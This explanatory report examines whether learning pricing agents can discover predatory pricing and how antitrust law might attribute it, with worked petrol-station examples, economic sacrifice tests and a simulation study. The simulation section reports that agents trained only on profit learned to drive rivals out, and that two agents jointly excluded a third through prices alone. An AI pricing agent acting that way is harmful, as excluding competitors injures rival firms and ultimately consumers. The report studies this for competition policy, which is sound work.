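# Predatory pricing by learning algorithms: whether agents can discover it and whether antitrust law can attribute it

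## Predatory pricing and pricing agents that learn

In predatory pricing, a firm cuts its prices to drive a rival out of a market, then earns back the lost profit once the rival has gone. Competition law in the United States and the European Union restricts the practice, although American courts have been sceptical of most claims of predation. Software now sets many of the prices that shoppers pay, and some of it learns to set them by trial and error. Such software might learn predatory pricing without being instructed to, and a court would then have to decide whose act it was.

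Leslie (2023), in *Predatory Pricing Algorithms*, divides predatory pricing into two phases. In the predation phase, the firm gives up profit by setting prices so low that rivals cannot make money, which drives them out of the market. In the recoupment phase, it charges a monopoly price and recovers what it gave up. Leslie describes a firm that sells below its own costs. Economists often use a wider definition, and Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler (2025), in *Algorithmic Predation*, include prices that still cover the firm's costs but that its competitors cannot survive for long.

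Suppose two petrol stations on a long road, with no others nearby, both charge €1.90 a litre. One belongs to a chain with plenty of cash, which cuts the station's price to €1.60. The other, an independent, has to match the cut, loses money for a hundred days and closes. The chain then raises its price to €2.00.

On day ten, nobody on the road could have known why the chain had cut its price. It might have found a cheaper supplier or wanted more customers, and drivers were better off either way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US federal antitrust agencies, answers almost the same complaint in its public guidance, from a station owner who cannot match a discount down the street. The agency replies that pricing below a competitor's costs is common in competitive markets, and that sometimes the cheaper firm is just more efficient. It regards real predation as rare, and as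 particularly unlikely in petrol retailing because there are usually too many sellers to drive out, which is why this story is set on an empty road. Predation and competition both begin with low prices and can be told apart only later. An authority that steps in early may therefore block a discount that is good for customers, but if it waits for the price to rise, the rival will already be gone.

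### Three measures of cost

Whether a price is "below cost" depends on the measure of cost. Suppose the chain's station sells 1,000 litres a day. Fuel costs €1.45 a litre, and attendants' wages, which rise in steps as sales grow, come to €50 a day. Rent and insurance cost €200 a day however much the station sells.

| Measure | Calculation | Per litre |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost: the cost of one more litre | fuel only | €1.45 |
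| Average variable cost: costs that change with output, divided by litres sold | (€1,450 + €50) ÷ 1,000 | €1.50 |
| Average total cost: all costs, divided by litres sold | (€1,500 + €200) ÷ 1,000 | €1.70 |

At €1.60 the station is below average total cost but above average variable cost. It loses €100 a day, but it would lose €200 if it closed for the day, because the rent is due anyway. A station with no predatory intent might therefore stay open at that price. At €1.48 it loses €220 a day and would do better to close. At €1.40 every extra litre adds to the loss. The meaning of "below-cost pricing" therefore depends on the measure of cost, and which measure to use is itself a legal dispute.

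In the same example, the station earned €200 a day at €1.90 a litre. At €1.60, it loses €100 a day because the independent matches the cut and sales don't change. Its profit sacrifice, the difference between what it would have earned at the higher price and what it did earn, is €300 a day, or €30,000 over the hundred days. If it then sells 1,500 litres a day at €2.00, with average variable cost still at €1.50, it earns €550 a day. That is €350 more than before the price war, so it recovers the €30,000 after 86 days.

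A firm can also push a rival out without selling below its own cost on any measure, which is called above-cost exclusion. If the independent's average total cost were €1.85, the chain could charge €1.75, earn five cents on every litre and leave the independent losing ten.

### How a pricing agent learns

A pricing agent is software that sets a seller's prices without a person approving each one. The simplest agents follow a fixed rule, such as "undercut the lowest price by one cent". In *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) write this type of rule as a formula in which the current price equals the lowest rival price in the last period minus a fixed step. If two petrol stations both ran the one-cent version once a day, starting from €1.90, they would reach €1.50 in forty days. One commercial tool for online sellers is advertised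 as setting a new price every two minutes, which would cover the same forty steps in 80 minutes. Most such tools let the seller set a minimum price to prevent losses. Without a minimum, two of these rules could drive a weaker seller out of business, even though neither formula includes the rival's exit or any profits afterwards.

In reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies a goal, here profit, and the agent adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to get more of it. In each period the agent receives an observation, such as yesterday's two prices and its own sales, and sets a price. After the market responds, the agent receives a reward, which is its profit for that period. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into prices. The policy may be close to random at first, but training shifts it towards prices that led to more profit.

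An agent that always set the best price it had found so far would soon stop learning, so designers build in exploration, which means the agent occasionally sets some other price. They accept the likely loss to get the data. An agent that began at €1.90 and never explored would have no data on what happens at €1.60.

The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much next period's profit counts relative to today's. Predation loses money first and makes it later, so whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on this number. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, the chain's hundred days of sacrifice cost about €19,000 in present value, while the extra €350 a day afterwards is worth only about €12,800, even if it lasts for ever. An agent with that setting should not prey on the independent. At 0.999, the sacrifice costs about €28,600 and the gain is worth about €317,000.

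Q-learning, a standard method in pricing research, shows how a loss today can come to look worthwhile. The agent keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each price in each situation it has met. After every period it corrects the estimate for the price it just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + discount factor × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is a small number that controls how fast the estimates change. If a rival closes and high profits follow, the estimates for the situations just before the closure go up. Over many repetitions, the increase spreads back to earlier situations, in principle as far as the first price cut. Other methods don't use a table of estimates. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for example, uses the total reward from sampled runs to adjust a neural network that outputs prices directly.

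Some learning algorithms do not look ahead in this way. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) contrasts Q-learning and PPO with simpler online learners, which shift towards prices that have been profitable but do not explicitly calculate how today's price will change an opponent's later behaviour. A seller can therefore truthfully advertise software as "self-learning" even if its calculations leave out the profit to be made after a rival exits.

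Researchers commonly train pricing agents by self-play, in which several agents learn against one another in the same simulated market. Each agent's rivals are also changing their policies, which can disrupt its learning. Wang and colleagues found that when two Q-learning agents explored at the same time, it was harder for either to find the most profitable strategy. A single Q-learning agent facing a rival that followed a fixed undercutting rule settled on the monopoly price.

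### What sellers use today

Most pricing software in use follows rules. Wang and colleagues report that Amazon, eBay, Shopify, Walmart and Google Shopping all offer simple rule-based tools free to the merchants on their sites. Chen's *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* (2026) cites 2018 data from a Dutch marketplace, where over 80 per cent of products with three or more sellers had at least one seller using a simple repricing tool. Airlines have priced by algorithm for decades. *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), summarises a 2024 Italian inquiry into domestic flights, which found that most of the airlines' tools still ran on rules and human control.

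It is much harder to say how many sellers use agents that learn. Calzolari and Hanspach (2024), in *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, catalogued 185 repricing tools from 130 firms, some costing only a few dozen euros a month. According to the published version of that study, as cited in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), 27 per cent of repricing companies describe their algorithms as self-learning. This is a share of vendors, not sellers, and it is based on the vendors' marketing claims because Calzolari and Hanspach had no access to the code. The catalogue also omits software that large retailers build for themselves, which is likely to include the most capable agents.

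Most of the public evidence on reinforcement learning for pricing comes from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group. Its researchers tested learning agents with real prices on its Tmall marketplace, and the agents earned more than expert human pricing did across thousands of products. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, reports that the team first trained the agents on old sales records, because learning from nothing with live prices would have lost money. The agents used a discount factor of 0.99, meaning they valued a reward one period later at 99% of an immediate one. Chen judges that deep-learning models built specifically for pricing, which include the Tmall agents, are still uncommon in commercial use.

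The use of AI in pricing may be growing, and fastest among big firms. Firms do not publicly report how they set prices, so economists writing for the Kansas City Fed, a regional bank of the US central banking system, searched job advertisements for pricing roles that call for AI skills. The share of pricing jobs that call for these skills rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024, and firms that were already large in 2010 were much more likely to hire for them. These jobs could just as easily involve demand forecasting as learning agents. Still, adoption by large firms matters most for predatory pricing, because a predatory firm must be able to outlast its rivals.

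Language models are a newer way to set prices. *AI and collusion* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes them as cheap predictive technology that businesses can use to inform or automate pricing. McKinsey's *The AI advantage in B2B pricing* draws on a November 2025 survey in which generally under 10 per cent of respondents used agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) for business-to-business pricing. Such systems need not have been trained on profit by reinforcement learning, so the survey does not measure how common Tmall-type agents are.

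### The law, and three separate questions

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits a firm from monopolising a market through anticompetitive conduct, which can include predatory pricing.

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a dominant firm from abusing its position. The article's examples of abuse include "unfair purchase or selling prices", and it covers predatory pricing.

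Both provisions deal with what a single firm does, but most writing on pricing algorithms is about collusion, where rivals keep prices high together. In 2023, Leslie found a considerable literature on algorithms that fix prices and none on how algorithmic pricing could violate section 2. *Algorithmic Predation and Exclusion* (Cheng and Nowag, 2023) took up the subject, but in 2025 Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler still described the literature on predation by algorithmic agents as almost non-existent. The OECD calls collusion the predominant focus of competition authorities' work on pricing algorithms too. The CMA's post mentions exclusion only briefly, citing a 2025 paper by Nikandrova and Parekh on language-model agents that learned exclusionary strategies.

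Researchers also can't simply reread the collusion experiments for signs of predation. In the baseline market that Wang and colleagues simulated, a fixed set of sellers chose among ten prices, from the competitive price up to the monopoly price. Agents in that market could not discover predation because they could not charge less than the competitive price or drive a rival out.

The limited literature on algorithmic predation often concerns a firm that has already decided to use predatory pricing. Leslie argues that software makes the predation phase cheaper for such a firm by letting it offer below-cost prices only to its rivals' customers while still charging its own customers full price. The OECD makes a similar point. In both accounts, a person chooses the strategy and software carries it out.

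Simulation can help show whether an agent instructed only to earn profit will learn to exclude a rival. Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler provide the most direct evidence so far. Their agents could not charge less than their own unit cost, so the results apply to above-cost exclusion and leave open whether an agent would learn to sell at a loss.

Whether an agent has learned to predate does not settle whether its conduct meets a legal test. An agent might learn to drive out a rival at prices that a court considers lawful. The one-cent rule, which involves no learning, might take a dominant seller's price below every measure of cost.

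The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) lists the attribution of liability as a separate concern from the exclusion of rivals by dominant firms. A firm that switches on the one-cent rule has chosen that rule, but a firm that rents a learning agent and tells it to maximise profit has chosen neither the price nor the strategy. The vendor may know even less about what the agent does in any one market. Chen notes that a single repricing company on Amazon had more than 55,000 merchants in its data.

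## When a price cut counts as predation in economics

Economists judge whether a price cut is predatory by where the firm expected its profit to come from, not just by whether a rival closed. Ordover and Willig's influential 1981 paper, *An Economic Definition of Predation*, defines a practice as predatory if it is worth doing only because of the rival's exit. Their test compares what the firm did with a milder alternative, such as a smaller price cut, assuming that the rival stays in business either way. If the milder option would have earned more on that assumption, the firm gave up profit that it could recover only through the rival's exit.

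They illustrate the test with two firms. The figures are the value today of each firm's future profits.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut, rival leaves | 110 | 110 |
| Price cut, rival stays | 100 | 100 |
| Milder action, rival stays | 105 | 95 |

Both firms cut their prices, and both earn 110 after the rival leaves. Firm A's cut was predatory because, if the rival had stayed, Firm A would have earned 100 with the cut and 105 without it. Firm B would have cut its price even if the rival had stayed, since it would have earned 100 with the cut and 95 without it. An outsider who saw only the price cuts, the exits and the final profits could not tell the two firms apart, because they differ in the lower two rows of the table, which show outcomes that never happened. Ordover and Willig accept that a test requiring such data would be hard to administer, so they use their definition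 to derive simpler tests.

One of these is a price floor. Suppose the chain's petrol station from the earlier example sells at €1.40 a litre when an extra litre costs it €1.45. It loses five cents on that litre. If today's sales have no other effect on future profit, the only reason to sell it is to help drive the independent out. A price above cost can still involve a sacrifice of profit, so Firm A might have covered its costs throughout.

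The alternative must also be one that could survive competition. Ordover and Willig do not treat a firm as sacrificing profit just because it refuses to keep prices high alongside its rival, as a cartel would. Suppose the two petrol stations had stayed at €1.90 only because neither wanted to start a price war, and ordinary competition would have brought both down to €1.75. The chain's station would then have earned €50 a day, so its profit sacrifice at €1.60 would be €150 a day instead of €300. Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler measure predation in their simulation against a related benchmark, the outcome that would arise if no firm could leave the market.

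### Price cuts with other explanations

A more efficient firm can drive out a less efficient one without sacrificing profit. Suppose each litre costs the chain €1.70 and the independent €1.85, with no other costs. If the chain charges €1.84, the independent cannot match it and closes. The chain had no better option while the independent was there, because the independent could have undercut any price above €1.85. If the costs were reversed, the chain would have to sell below €1.70 to drive out the independent, losing more than 15 cents a litre. It would do better to raise its price or stop selling petrol, unless it expected the independent to leave. Under the definition, only the second price cut is predatory.

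A promotion that loses money at first can make business sense even if no rival leaves the market. In *Predatory Pricing*, Bolton, Brodley and Riordan describe an imaginary frozen-pizza maker that develops a better but more expensive cheese. Shoppers distrust claims about improved products, so the company sells the new pizza at the old price, below its short-run cost, for three months. It then raises the price, keeps its customers and is profitable within a year. Several cheaper rivals lose money and leave. The company recovers its losses because people like the pizza, even though the sequence of low price, exit and high price looks like predation.

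Firms also cut prices to match a competitor, to clear obsolete stock or to keep a business going through a slump. Low prices can be an investment too. A manufacturer may sell cheaply because it learns from making each unit how to make the next one for less, and a network may do so because each new user makes it more useful to the others. These investments are the hardest price cuts to classify, because the same sale can improve the firm's position and weaken its rival's.

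A firm can also lose money on a price cut by mistake. A station manager might cut the price to €1.60, expecting hundreds of extra drivers. If they don't come, the station loses money, and the independent may still close. Judged only by its results, the cut looks like predation, because it was unprofitable without the exit and perhaps profitable with it. Ordover and Willig avoid this problem by assuming that businesspeople know how their actions affect their own profits and their rivals'. Where the outcome is uncertain, they use expected profits, so the test depends on what the firm could expect when it set the price.

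That assumption is harder to make about a pricing agent early in its training. If the agent charges €1.60 while exploring, what it learns may be worth the loss even if the independent survives, so the price is closer to an investment than to predation. Exploration would not explain why a trained agent charged €1.60 only when the independent was close to failing.

### Why predation might pay

For much of the second half of the twentieth century, many American scholars doubted that predation made sense as a strategy. Bolton and colleagues trace the argument to John McGee, who in 1958 re-examined the trial record of Standard Oil, then regarded as the classic predator. McGee argued that a large firm loses more than its small victim in a price war because it sells more units at the low price. An efficient victim can borrow to survive. If it fails anyway, somebody can buy its plant and reopen it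 as soon as the predator raises its price. Robert Bork was a leading member of the Chicago school, which held that markets usually correct such attempts on their own. He concluded in 1978 that predation "probably does not exist".

Later theories identify when these defences fail. A bank that sees a borrower's profits fall may be unable to tell predation from bad management, and may stop lending in either case. A firm that operates in many markets can fight one entrant to gain a reputation that keeps others away. A predator can also use low prices to mislead a rival into thinking that the predator's costs are low or that demand is weak, or to spoil the rival's test of a new product. In another theory, a firm sells to early buyers at a loss to prevent its rival from ever becoming large enough to survive. Ordover and Willig point out that the objection about reopening plants assumes that returning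 to a market costs little, yet by then the staff may have found other jobs and customers may have forgotten the brand.

The historical record does not support Bork's conclusion. In the nineteenth century, a group of shipping lines in the China trade sent empty ships to Hankow to underbid a newcomer. A study of British shipping at the turn of the twentieth century documented 14 cases in which entry led to predatory pricing, and the entrant left in six of them. The frequency of predation is harder to establish. Roland Koller's 1969 survey of 23 court cases with good records found seven attempts, four of which succeeded. But a later survey by Zerbe and Cooper found predatory pricing in 27 of 40 litigated cases. Both surveys omit settled disputes and victims that sold out without suing.

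### A model in which new rivals keep arriving

Most of the theories above assume that someone is poorly informed. *A Dynamic Model of Predation* (Rey, Spiegel and Stahl, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, both firms know all the costs and profits, no firm is short of cash, and new rivals may keep arriving indefinitely. The model therefore tests the Chicago objection directly.

An established firm, the incumbent, faces one possible rival at a time. Each period begins in one of two states.

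- In the monopoly state, the incumbent is alone. With a fixed probability, a potential entrant appears and decides whether to pay a one-off cost and enter. If it enters, the two firms share the market for that period, and the next period begins in the competitive state.
- In the competitive state, the incumbent either accommodates the rival, which means sharing the market, or preys on it. The rival sees this choice and then stays or leaves. If it leaves, the next period begins in the monopoly state.

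The incumbent's decision depends on a cost-benefit ratio:

ratio = (shared-market profit − predation profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − shared-market profit)

The numerator is the profit the incumbent sacrifices in one period of predation, and the denominator is the extra profit it earns in each later period of monopoly, both compared with sharing the market. Suppose the incumbent earns 10 a month as a monopolist, 6 when it shares the market and −1 when it preys on the rival. The ratio is 7 ÷ 4, or 1.75, so the incumbent needs 1.75 months of undiscounted monopoly profit to recoup one month of predation.

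Whether predation pays depends on how long the monopoly lasts and how much the incumbent values later profits. If entrants come in whenever they can, the monopoly lasts only until the next one appears. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9 and a 0.2 chance of a new entrant each month, the first month of monopoly is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of a month today, the second 0.72 squared, and so on. The series sums to 0.72 ÷ 0.28, or 2.57 months, which is the highest ratio of sacrifice to monthly gain at which the incumbent would prey on one entrant after another. Here the incumbent gives up 7 to gain 4 a month, a ratio of 1.75, so predation pays. Its expected gain is 4 × 2.57, or about 10.3.

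If the chance of a new entrant rises to 0.5, the limit falls to 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or 0.82. The expected gain is then only about 3.3, so the incumbent should share the market, as Bork's argument implies.

The calculation changes if the prospect of predation keeps everyone else out. The incumbent then has a permanent monopoly, and the limit is the discount factor divided by one minus the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 9, and the incumbent gives up 7 to gain 36. An impatient incumbent with a discount factor of 0.5 would still not prey, because the limit is 1 and a sacrifice of 7 would bring in only 4.

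| Discount factor | Chance of a new entrant | Limit if rivals keep entering | Limit if rivals stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.57 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 1 |

### What the entrant expects

The limit that applies depends on the entrant's cost of entry. Suppose an entrant would earn 2 a month in a shared market and lose 3 in a month of predation. If entry costs 1.5, it can recover that in its first month, before the incumbent reacts, so it will enter even if it expects to be driven out a month later. If entry costs 5, it needs several months without predation to recover the cost, so it stays out if it expects predation.

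Rey and colleagues make two assumptions to rule out trivial cases. First, the entrant's monthly profit in a shared market must exceed the entry cost multiplied by one minus the discount factor. Here that threshold is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and below it no firm would enter even if the incumbent never preyed on entrants. Second, the entrant must lose money when the incumbent preys on it, because otherwise it would never leave.

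The model then has three possible equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which neither firm could gain by changing its own plan:

- **Accommodation.** The first entrant comes in and stays for good. This is an equilibrium if the ratio is at or above the limit for repeated entry, or if the entrant's shared-market profit is high enough for it to sit out a month of predation.
- **Recurrent predation.** Entrants come in for one period at a time, and the incumbent drives each of them out. One period's profit must cover the entry cost, and the ratio must be no higher than the limit for repeated entry.
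- **Monopolisation.** Nobody enters, because everyone expects predation. One period's profit must not exceed the entry cost, and the ratio must be no higher than the limit for a permanent monopoly.

Predation and coexistence can both be possible outcomes in the same market. Suppose an entrant earns 2 in a month when it shares the market and loses 3 in a month of predation, with a monthly discount factor of 0.9. If it expects the price war to last one month, it stays, because later profits worth 18 outweigh a loss of 3 now. The incumbent has then wasted its money. If the entrant expects a price war every month, it leaves at once, which makes the price war worthwhile for the incumbent. Only the entrant's expectations differ between the two cases, since costs and demand are the same. Whenever both outcomes are possible, the incumbent earns more in the predatory one.

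In this model, easy entry rules out predation only if a new entrant is certain to appear every period and entry is free. Otherwise, predation is an equilibrium if it is cheap enough for the incumbent. The model cannot show how often real firms behave this way, because its incumbent has only two options, its entrant leaves immediately, and both know the exact payoff of every outcome.

The length of a period also matters. Rey and colleagues interpret it as the time an incumbent needs to react to a new rival. In their examples, the chipmaker Qualcomm took about nine months to respond when Icera, a smaller company, entered one of its markets in 2008, and American Airlines took about five months to respond to Vanguard Airlines on a route from Dallas in 1995. Software that reprices within minutes would leave an entrant much less time to recover its entry cost. If the entrant expected predation,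 a market that would otherwise have seen repeated entry and exit might see no entry, and therefore no price war, because the threat of one would be enough to keep the entrant out.

### Exclusion without a loss, and predation that helps buyers

If the incumbent's predation profit is +1 instead of −1, the ratio falls to 5 ÷ 4, or 1.25. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 0.2 chance of entry, this is well below the limit of 2.57, so recurrent predation is still profitable. The incumbent excludes its rival with above-cost prices and never makes a loss, but it sacrifices profit by earning 1 instead of 6 for a month because the rival will leave.

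A price below cost is not enough to exclude a rival either. The entrant that expected only one month of predation stayed because its future profits were worth 18, and it would have stayed whether the incumbent's profit that month was −1 or +1. Rey and colleagues therefore conclude that below-cost pricing is neither necessary nor sufficient for successful predation. They put more weight on whether the incumbent can recover its sacrifice, which the two limits measure.

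They also find that predation can leave society better off, because consumers pay less during price wars, and price wars are frequent if new rivals arrive often enough. A simple market based on their appendix illustrates this. The number of units buyers purchase is 100 minus the price, so at a price of 40 they buy 60. An extra unit costs nothing to make. The incumbent normally sells 50 units, but it can open a second plant and sell 95 to drive a rival out. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay.

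| Period | Price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 50 | 1,250 |
| Shared market | 25 | 2,812 |
| Predation | 5 | 4,512 |

Before fixed costs, the incumbent earns 2,500, 1,250 and 475 in these periods, which gives a ratio of 0.62. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 0.5 chance of entry, the limit is 0.82, so recurrent predation is profitable as long as one period's profit covers the entry cost. In the long run, the market spends a third of its time in each kind of period. Average consumer surplus is 2,858, slightly more than the 2,812 buyers would get if the two firms always shared the market, so a ban on predation would make these buyers a little worse off.

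The result reverses when rivals enter less often. If the chance of entry is 0.2, the market is a monopoly two-thirds of the time and average consumer surplus falls to 2,054. A ban would then help buyers considerably. It would also help wherever the fear of predation keeps every rival out, because buyers there pay the monopoly price and never get periods of low prices. The table also leaves out the cost of repeated entry. Each new rival pays to enter, and much of that money is wasted when it leaves. Rey and colleagues also compare a ban with rules that temporarily freeze an incumbent's behaviour after a rival enters or leaves.

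### Predation and the race to cut costs

Rey and colleagues leave out one of the main innocent reasons for low prices, that a firm's costs may fall as it gains experience. Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2019) build their model around this reason in *Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model*. Two firms compete for one customer per period. A new firm's unit cost is 10 and falls by a quarter each time the firm's experience doubles, until it levels off at 3.25.

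In this model, a sale is worth more to a firm than the profit on it. The sale moves the firm along its own learning curve, and Besanko and colleagues call this reason for wanting it the advantage-building motive. The sale also stops the rival from making it and learning from it, which gives the firm an advantage-denying motive. They split each motive to isolate the part that comes from making the rival more likely to leave.

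With one set of costs and demand, they find three equilibria. In the aggressive one, two new firms each start with a price of about −35, offering to pay their first customer to take a product that costs 10 to make. The firm that wins the sale then charges between 0.08 and 1.24 for as long as its rival has no experience. The rival has a 22 per cent chance of leaving in each period it makes no sale, and if it leaves, the winner raises its price. In the accommodative equilibrium, the firms start at about 5, both survive, and the average long-run price is 5.24, compared with 8.26 in the aggressive equilibrium. The third equilibrium falls between these two.

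The split shows when a low price is no longer an investment in lower costs. After enough sales, the leader in the aggressive equilibrium has nothing left to learn. Its cost is 3.25, yet it charges only 1.24 when its rival is inexperienced. The advantage-building motive is now zero, and the price is low entirely because any sale the rival made would help it learn and survive.

Besanko and colleagues define five sacrifice tests. Each checks whether the firm would have earned more from a higher price, leaving aside the effects of its pricing that count as predatory. The tests differ in which effects those are. One uses Ordover and Willig's assumption that the rival is certain to stay. Another uses a 1997 definition by Cabral and Riordan, who objected to that assumption because a rival may be in danger of failing for reasons of its own. They argued that the rival's existing chance of exit is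 a fairer benchmark.

All five tests classify the aggressive equilibrium's price war as predatory. The two broadest also count much milder pricing as predatory, including some prices above the firm's current marginal cost and some set by the smaller firm. To estimate the effect of enforcement, Besanko and colleagues recalculated the equilibria with firms forced to ignore the effects that each test treats as predatory. The table shows consumer surplus over the life of the industry, discounted to its start, for the aggressive and accommodative equilibria.

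| What firms must ignore when setting prices | Aggressive | Accommodative |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 104.2 | 109.1 |
| All effects on future profit | no such equilibrium | 59.7 |
| All effects on the rival's experience | no such equilibrium | 102.1 |
| Any chance that the rival leaves this period | 98.1 | 109.1 |
| Any change in the rival's chance of leaving this period | 98.8 | 109.1 |
| Only the direct gain from making exit more likely | 98.1 | 109.1 |

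The first two restrictions eliminate the aggressive equilibrium, and long-run prices stay low. But buyers lose overall because they miss the very low prices of the early price war. The loss is greatest when firms must ignore all future profit, because they then have no reason to price low in order to learn. The three narrower restrictions leave the aggressive equilibrium in place but raise its early prices. In their earlier paper, *The Economics of Predation* (2014), Besanko and colleagues also found that such restrictions work mainly by eliminating predatory equilibria. The figures in the table come from a single illustrative market, and the economists advise an authority to fit the model to the industry it is investigating before applying any of the tests.

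## The simulation in which agents learned to drive out rivals

In *Algorithmic Predation*, Pieroth and colleagues took a market model that Reinhard Selten published in 1965, added a rule that removes failing firms, and let learning agents compete in it with profit as their only goal. Nobody had worked out the equilibrium of this model once firms could leave, so part of their aim was to use the agents to find one.

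### How the market works

Three firms sell the same product for four rounds, and in each round they set their prices simultaneously. Customers move between firms slowly, out of loyalty or because switching is a nuisance, which Selten called demand inertia. Each firm therefore has its own level of demand, D, which is the price at which it would sell nothing. Its sales are D minus its price, so:

profit = (price − cost) × (D − price)

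A firm with a D of 1 and a unit cost of 0.8 that charges 0.9 sells 0.1 units at a margin of 0.1, for a profit of 0.01. After each round, demand shifts towards the firms that charged less than average:

next D = current D + average price − own price

A low price is therefore an investment even if nobody leaves, because the firm gives up some profit now and has more customers later.

If a firm's D falls below its unit cost, it leaves permanently because no one will buy from it at a price that covers that cost. Its customers move to the remaining firms, and no new firms enter. Profit counts equally in every round. Agents cannot charge less than their own unit cost. Because the model has no fixed costs, marginal, average variable and average total cost are equal, so the price floor rules out below-cost pricing by all three measures.

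### Two rounds by hand

Suppose Firm X has a unit cost of 0.51 and its rivals, Y and Z, have a unit cost of 0.8. All three start with a D of 1. The prices below are illustrative, not ones that the agents learned.

| | X's price | Rivals' price | Average price | X's next D | Rivals' next D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.737 | 1.227 | 0.887 |
| Round 2 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.743 | 1.420 | 0.790 |

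After round 2, each rival's demand level, D, is 0.79, which is below its cost of 0.8, so both leave. X takes over their customers, and the model's formula raises its D from 1.42 to √(1.42² + 0.79² + 0.79²), or 1.81. A monopolist in this model earns the most by pricing halfway between its cost and its D, so X charges 1.16. It earns 0.42 in each of the last two rounds, compared with nothing in round 1 and 0.027 in round 2.

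Neither rival made a loss. Each earned 0.0075 in round 1 and 0.0019 in round 2, and they left because the model removes any firm whose demand has fallen as far as theirs had. They could have survived round 2 by charging 0.80, which would have left their demand at 0.803, but they would have earned nothing that round and had almost no demand to exploit afterwards.

If Y alone dropped to 0.80, Z would leave and Y would gain some of its customers. That would raise Y's demand from 0.817 to 0.943, well above its cost. Holding out is therefore worth much more to one rival if the other gives up.

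### The experiment

Pieroth and colleagues fixed the cost of Y and Z at 0.8 and tried 60 evenly spaced values for X's cost, from 0.42 to 0.95. They trained the agents by self-play with two algorithms, PPO and Reinforce, an older method that also adjusts a neural network towards prices that earned more. Before setting its price, each agent saw every firm's demand in one version of the market and only the round number in the other. They ran every combination five times, changing the random seed that determines the random choices made in training, for 1,200 runs in all. Each run covered 20 million four-round games and took at most ten minutes on one graphics card.

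Agents that learn against one another may never reach stable prices, or may settle on prices that one of them could easily improve on. Pieroth and colleagues therefore checked how close each result was to an equilibrium. They held two trained agents fixed and searched a fine grid of alternative policies for the third to see how much more it could have earned. The search grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so they limited the game to four.

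Across all the runs, no agent could have gained more than 0.032. When X's cost was below 0.685, its possible gain was at most 5 per cent of what it could have earned. The check is less reassuring about the rivals, because in the same runs Y or Z could have gained up to 0.010, which in the worst case was about half of what it could have earned. Pieroth and colleagues attribute the high percentage to the rivals' tiny profits, and 0.010 is negligible beside X's earnings. But when X's cost is 0.51, a rival that cannot be removed earns only about 0.011 over the whole game, so an error of 0.010 could affect whether a rival tries to stay.

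### What the agents learned

The outcome depended on X's cost, and the study sorts the results into four regimes.

| Regime | X's cost | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Far below the rivals' | Y and Z |
| Predation | Below the rivals', by less | One of Y and Z |
| Competition | Closer to the rivals' | Nobody |
| Marginalisation | Well above the rivals' | X |

When X's cost was 0.51, PPO agents that saw only the round number ended up in the predation regime. X started with prices close to its cost, and one rival was gone by the third round. X and the surviving rival then raised their prices. In the marginalisation regime, Y and Z together pushed X out, although they were separate agents that could communicate only through their prices.

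These regimes appeared with both algorithms and in both versions of the market. Nobody told any agent to exclude a rival, and no agent's reward included a term for exit. The study therefore supports the claim that agents trained only on profit can learn to exclude rivals, at least in a market that removes weak firms and gives their customers to the survivors.

### Measuring the sacrifice

To decide whether the low prices were predatory, Pieroth and colleagues built a measure on Ordover and Willig's definition, under which the firm gives up profit that only the rival's exit can repay. They call it the predatory incentive:

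predatory incentive = recoupment − sacrifice

The sacrifice is the total by which the firm's profit falls short of the no-exit benchmark in the rounds before a rival leaves. Recoupment is the total by which its profit exceeds the benchmark from the exit onwards. If no rival leaves, the measure is zero.

The study gives equations for the no-exit benchmark when agents see only the round number. Solving these equations for costs of 0.51, 0.8 and 0.8, with the price floor in place, gives results that can be compared with the example worked by hand.

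| Round | X's price, no exit possible | X's profit | X's price in the example | X's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.078 | 0.55 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.169 | 1.16 | 0.420 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.191 | 1.16 | 0.420 |

X sacrifices 0.05 in round 2 and recoups about 0.48 in rounds 3 and 4, so its predatory incentive is about 0.43.

X's price of 0.51 in round 1 contributes nothing to the sacrifice, although it looks the most aggressive. X would sell at cost in that round even against rivals that could never leave, because the customers it wins bring in profit later. Without the price floor, it would go lower. With the other prices unchanged, charging 0.50 in round 1 would cost X 0.005 and bring in about 0.0057 in later rounds. Rerunning the simulation without the floor should therefore produce some below-cost pricing even where there is no predation.

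X's price cut from 0.64 to 0.55 in round 2 is predatory, though a smaller cut would have been enough. In the benchmark, the rivals' demand settles at about 0.81, barely above their cost. If they kept to their benchmark prices, X could push their demand below 0.8 by charging 0.61. Because X's cost advantage is so large, ordinary competition already brings its rivals close to exit, and X needs only a small cut to drive them out.

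In the study, X's predatory incentive was highest in the dominance regime, lower but still positive in the predation regime, and zero under competition. Under marginalisation, Y and Z had the positive incentives.

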